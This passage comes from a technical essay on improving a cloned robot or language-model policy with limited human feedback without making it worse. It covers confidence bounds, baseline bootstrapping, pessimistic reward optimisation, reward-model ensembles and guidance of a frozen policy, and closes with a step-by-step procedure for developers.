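At 95% confidence, the chance of adopting a policy below the floor is at most 5%. This guarantee depends on keeping the data used to choose a candidate separate from the data used to test it, because a developer who tried many candidates on the same data would eventually find one that passed by luck. Repeating the whole procedure for k rounds raises the bound to k times 5%, as Thomas (2017) notes in the *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, so ten rounds could carry a risk of up to 50%.

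Because the old policy produced the trajectories, step 3 has to reweight them by importance sampling. It multiplies each return by

w = ∏ π_new(action | state)/π_old(action | state),

taken over every step. Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often then count for more. On a standard control problem, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the strictest bound accepted an improved policy after 900 trajectories. A bootstrap bound, which is only approximately valid, could do so with as few as 50, and fewer than 0.6% of the accepted policies were below the floor.

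Because w is a product, small differences between the policies compound over a long task. Suppose the old policy chooses each of two actions half the time and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The average squared weight then grows by a factor of 1.04 per step, and the effective number of trajectories is the actual number divided by this average. For a thousand trajectories, the effective number is about 680 at 10 steps, 20 at 100 steps, and less than one at 500 steps.

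Text has the same problem. The average squared weight is at least e^K, where K is the KL divergence of the new policy from the old. For the summariser that Stiennon and colleagues trained to a divergence of 14, more than a million recorded summaries would be about as informative as one fresh summary.

The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same and that the recorded returns are the true reward. If a learned reward model supplies the returns, the guarantee applies only to that model's scores. The floor is also usually an estimate of the old policy's performance, so if it is too low by chance, a new policy can truly exceed it and still be worse than the old one.

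### Copy the start where the data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method, SPIBB, designed to keep the new policy from performing worse than the old one. The method counts how often each action appears in each state of the recorded data. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. Elsewhere, it can change the probabilities to improve on the old policy.

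For example, suppose the old policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain too few examples of the third. The new policy keeps that action at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value. A KL penalty uses the same weight β everywhere, while this rule restrains the policy only where data are scarce. *More for Less* (2023) explains that earlier guarantees needed enough samples of every state-action pair. Bootstrapping removes that requirement.

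Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls below the old one by no more than

(4V/(1 − γ))·√((2/N)·log(2·S·A·2^S/δ)) − estimated gain,

where V is the largest possible return, γ the discount, and S and A the numbers of states and actions. The theorem assumes that the old policy is known and collected the data, and that the states and actions are finite.

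The required counts are very large even in a small problem. One of the paper's tests is a grid of 25 squares with four actions, where the old policy scores 0.4 and the best possible policy scores 0.6. If γ = 0.95, δ = 5%, and the estimated gain is the full 0.2 gap, ruling out any loss requires a threshold of about 8 million visits per pair. The experiments used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20.

Those small thresholds still worked well. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning from the data improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced a disastrous one, because an action tried once or twice looked good by luck. With bootstrapping, even the worst 1% did at least as well as the old policy, except when the threshold was low and there were very few trajectories.

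The case for keeping the starting policy also gets stronger as that policy gets better. In randomly generated problems with a poor starting policy, ordinary learning was safe, and bootstrapping was too cautious on small datasets. With a very good starting policy, only bootstrapping avoided serious losses in the worst runs.

A developer with only human demonstrations does not know the demonstrator's exact action probabilities. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) prove a version of the guarantee for a baseline estimated from the data, such as a cloned policy. In their experiments, using the estimate instead of the true baseline reduced performance only slightly.

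Counting is harder to use with robots and text. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so every count would be zero or one. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues instead counted nearby states as partial matches. This improved the old policy, while ordinary deep Q-learning made it worse, but the theorem doesn't cover this method. The statistical survey of RLHF by Liu and colleagues points out that many methods for language models treat the prompt as the state and the entire response as one action. Almost every response is then new, so a strict count threshold would return the starting policy unchanged.

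### Optimise a lower bound on the reward

Pessimistic methods use uncertainty about the reward instead of counts. The policy maximises the lowest reward consistent with the labels, rather than the reward model's best estimate.

Suppose labellers preferred answer A to answer B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and compared answer C with B only once, when C won. Maximum likelihood estimates A's reward as 0.41 above B's, and C's as infinitely far above B's, or as far as the model allows. A policy that maximises this estimate always answers C. If C would really lose 70% of comparisons with B, it would still win a single comparison 30% of the time, and more comparisons of A with B would not correct the error. A pessimistic policy instead compares the lower ends of the 95% intervals, which are about 0.28 for A and −3.7 for C, so it chooses A.

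Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this difference can persist however many labels there are. In their four-action example, the policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward stays at least 0.1 below the best policy on average, for any number of comparisons n above one, while the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The reward estimate converges in directions that the comparisons cover, and the harm comes from choosing an action in a direction they hardly cover.

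Their algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. It finds the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, draws a confidence set around it, and chooses the policy π with the highest value of

(φ_π − v)·θ̂ − f·‖φ_π − v‖.

Here φ_π is the policy's average feature vector, v is a reference vector and f is the radius of the confidence set. The norm is large in directions that few comparisons covered.

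Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data, but v can also be the average features of the starting policy. With the second choice, the starting policy scores exactly zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. If the true weights lie inside the confidence set, the chosen policy's score is a lower bound on its true gain over the start. The chosen policy is therefore no worse than the start, at the set's confidence level.

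This guarantee has three practical weaknesses. First, the radius f scales roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of labels. A language model with 7 billion parameters typically has 4,096 features, so with 300 labels d/n is about 14, and most feature directions have no data. Second, a neural network that also learns its features has no simple confidence set, so developers have to approximate it. Zhu and colleagues regard InstructGPT's penalty for leaving the original policy as one approximation. Third, pessimism protects against missing data but not against consistently wrong labels. If labellers favour long answers, more labels shrink the confidence set around the wrong weights.

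### An imitation loss as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turned pessimism into a small change to DPO. They start from a contest in which the policy maximises its reward while an adversary picks the reward model. The adversary wants a model that fits the labels and also gives the policy as little advantage as possible over a baseline policy. Under regularity conditions, solving this contest is equivalent to minimising

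DPO loss + ηβ·E[−log π(y)],

where y comes from the baseline and η sets the strength of the extra term. In their experiments the baseline was the set of preferred responses, so the extra term is an ordinary SFT loss on those responses. They call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

The added loss addresses likelihood displacement. In the earlier example with No, Never and Yes, the intended policy and the middle displaced one had the same DPO loss. Their imitation losses on the preferred answer, No, are 0.29 and 1.48, so RPO favours the intended policy. Changing β alone would not do this, because it alters the size of each example's update but not its direction.

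The accompanying theorem bounds how far the policy can fall short of any other policy that the comparisons cover well. When that other policy is the starting policy, the bound is too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. If rewards span 3 units, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the policy falls at most 0.3 below the start takes about 2.5 million comparisons, even with the starting policy as the baseline and the simplest class of reward models.

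RPO did slightly better than DPO in experiments on two supervised models with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives results for the Gemma model, including a separate run that tested mathematics.

| Test | Supervised start | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 prefers it to the start | – | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| GSM8K | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |

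RPO's gain over DPO on GSM8K is just outside the margin of error of about ±4 points, and the other two differences between them are inconclusive. DPO hadn't harmed either model here, so the experiments can't show whether the imitation loss would stop a policy from getting worse. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is better evidence, because an imitation term prevented the fall in refusals there. Like any imitation, the extra loss is a drawback when the preferred responses are mediocre.

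### Several reward models and the errors they share

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores of five models: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. They followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, treating the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

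In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation, with or without flipped labels. Using the mean did not prevent it when labels were flipped. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Both cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a KL weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which limited the improvement. The ensemble thus let the policy move further before the errors made it worse.

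Taking the lowest score works only if at least one model does not overrate a bad response. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of overrating it. If the errors are independent, all five overrate it 0.03% of the time. If the error comes from a bias in the labels that all five models learn, the chance that they all overrate it stays at 20%. The variance penalty also misses this error, since models that are wrong in the same way give similar scores.

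Coste and colleagues' five models all started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same labels, differing only in the order of the data and the initial values of the output layer. The test flipped labels regardless of content, so it did not cover preferences that labellers might share, such as for longer or more flattering answers. Ensembles also need extra memory and computation (*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, 2024). For a developer with a few hundred labels, an ensemble is a reasonable check on random gaps in the data but a poor way to detect preferences the labellers share.

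### Retraining on corrections or guiding a frozen policy

Feedback can also improve behaviour without changing the starting policy's weights. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot arm that had to insert an Ethernet plug, a USB plug, a SATA connector and a charger. The researchers began with π0.5, a pretrained VLA, and cloned 50 demonstrations of each task. They then used 50 further episodes per task in which a person took over for a total of about two to five seconds.

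PreferenceFlow pairs each ten-step human correction with the movement the policy would have made from the same state. A small model learns to score the human movement higher. Like a diffusion policy, π0.5 produces each movement by gradually refining noise, and PreferenceFlow pushes the result towards a higher score at each refinement step. Two further training terms limit the strength of this push and keep it near zero around the movements in the original demonstrations.

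The researchers compared this with fine-tuning the whole policy to imitate the human corrections, apparently from the same episodes. Each success rate comes from 200 trials, 50 per task.

| Policy | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Cloned starting policy | 69.0% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate the corrections | 84.5% |
| PreferenceFlow | 90.5% |
| Best-scored of five movements from the frozen policy | 92.0% |
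| PreferenceFlow with randomised labels | 63.5% |
| PreferenceFlow without the limit on strength | 15.0% |
| PreferenceFlow without the term for demonstrations | 5.0% |

Both uses of the corrections clearly improved the starting policy. The 6-point advantage of guidance over imitation is slightly smaller than its margin of error of ±6.5 points. With only ten intervention episodes per task, guidance reached 78.5%, a gain slightly larger than its margin of error.

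The last two rows show that freezing the weights does not by itself protect performance, because a badly shaped score can still ruin the robot's movements. But the damage is easy to reverse, because setting the guidance strength to zero restores the starting policy exactly. Full fine-tuning is reversible only if the developer has kept the old weights, and it can't be turned down gradually in the same way.

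Imitating corrections raised success by 15.5 points here, whereas DAgger and Sirius did not improve OpenVLA in Xia and colleagues' simulated tasks. Both studies used 50 corrected episodes per task, so the number of episodes cannot explain the difference. A stronger pretrained model does not fully explain it either, since DAgger also did little for π0-FAST, which is stronger than OpenVLA.

A more likely reason is which actions the policy copied. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned only on the segments in which the person was in control. DAgger and Sirius cloned whole trajectories, including the robot's own actions, some of which led up to the mistakes. The tasks may also matter, because a slightly misaligned plug needs a short local correction and the policy can usually do the rest. Tang and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each task. Fine-tuning OpenVLA on only the human segments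 of Xia and colleagues' data could help separate these explanations.

### What to do with a cloned policy and a few hundred labels

The evidence supports a cautious order of work for a developer in this position. The numbers below are rough starting points.

1. Measure the starting policy before using any labels. Run a robot about 100 times, or a language model on a few hundred prompts, and record how each failure happened. Test the abilities that the labels do not cover too. If the policy never succeeds in 50 attempts, its success rate is probably below 6%, and it will produce few good attempts for feedback to reinforce. Collect demonstrations instead.

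2. Check the labels. Ask a second person to judge 50 of the pairs independently, and see whether the choices simply follow length, speed or some other surface feature. Then hold out about 100 labels and fit a reward model to the rest. An accuracy of 65% on 100 held-out pairs is better than chance, while 55% could easily be luck. If the model can't beat chance, don't optimise against it.

3. Try the use of feedback that is easiest to undo. With corrections, that means guiding the frozen policy or imitating the human segments, mixed with the original demonstrations. With comparisons, use best-of-n sampling with four or five responses.

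4. Fine-tune the weights only if selection is too slow or gains too little. Keep a penalty or an imitation term, save several checkpoints, and score them with a measure that played no part in training. Stop when that measure levels off, even if the proxy reward is still rising.

5. Choose one checkpoint and test it against the starting policy on fresh cases, in the same session. Decide beforehand how large a lead it needs.

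Selection in step 3 limits how much worse the responses can get, however inaccurate the reward model is. Choosing among n responses can make any response at most n times as likely, because the policy has to produce it first. In the three-response example, choosing among five could raise the worthless answer from 1% to at most 5%, while fine-tuning at β = 0.25 raised it to 48%. For a robot, the limit applies to each decision, so the risk can still build up over a long task.

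Step 5 follows the procedure of Thomas and colleagues but uses real trials instead of reweighted ones. The next table applies it to success rates near 50%, adopting the new policy only if a one-sided 95% lower bound on its lead over the starting policy is above zero.

| Trials per policy | Observed lead needed | Chance that a policy 10 points better passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 points | 26% |
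| 100 | 12 points | 41% |
| 200 | 8 points | 64% |
| 400 | 6 points | 88% |

With 100 trials, this rule rejects a policy that is 10 points better than the start more than half the time, and accepts one that is 10 points worse about once in a thousand. Choosing whichever policy scored higher would accept the better one 92% of the time and the worse one 8% of the time. The strict rule makes sense when the start is already good or a bad policy could cause injury or expense. If the start is poor and switching back is easy, the looser rule is preferable because it discards fewer improvements.

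A failed test is a reason to keep the start, and testing more checkpoints until one passes would defeat the purpose of the test. The failures recorded in step 1 can help decide what data to collect next. If the policy sometimes succeeds and people can reliably recognise its better attempts, more comparisons are worth collecting. If it lacks the skill or the format, demonstrations are the better choice, especially with fewer than 1,000 examples in total, where Raghavendra and colleagues found that demonstrations alone worked best.
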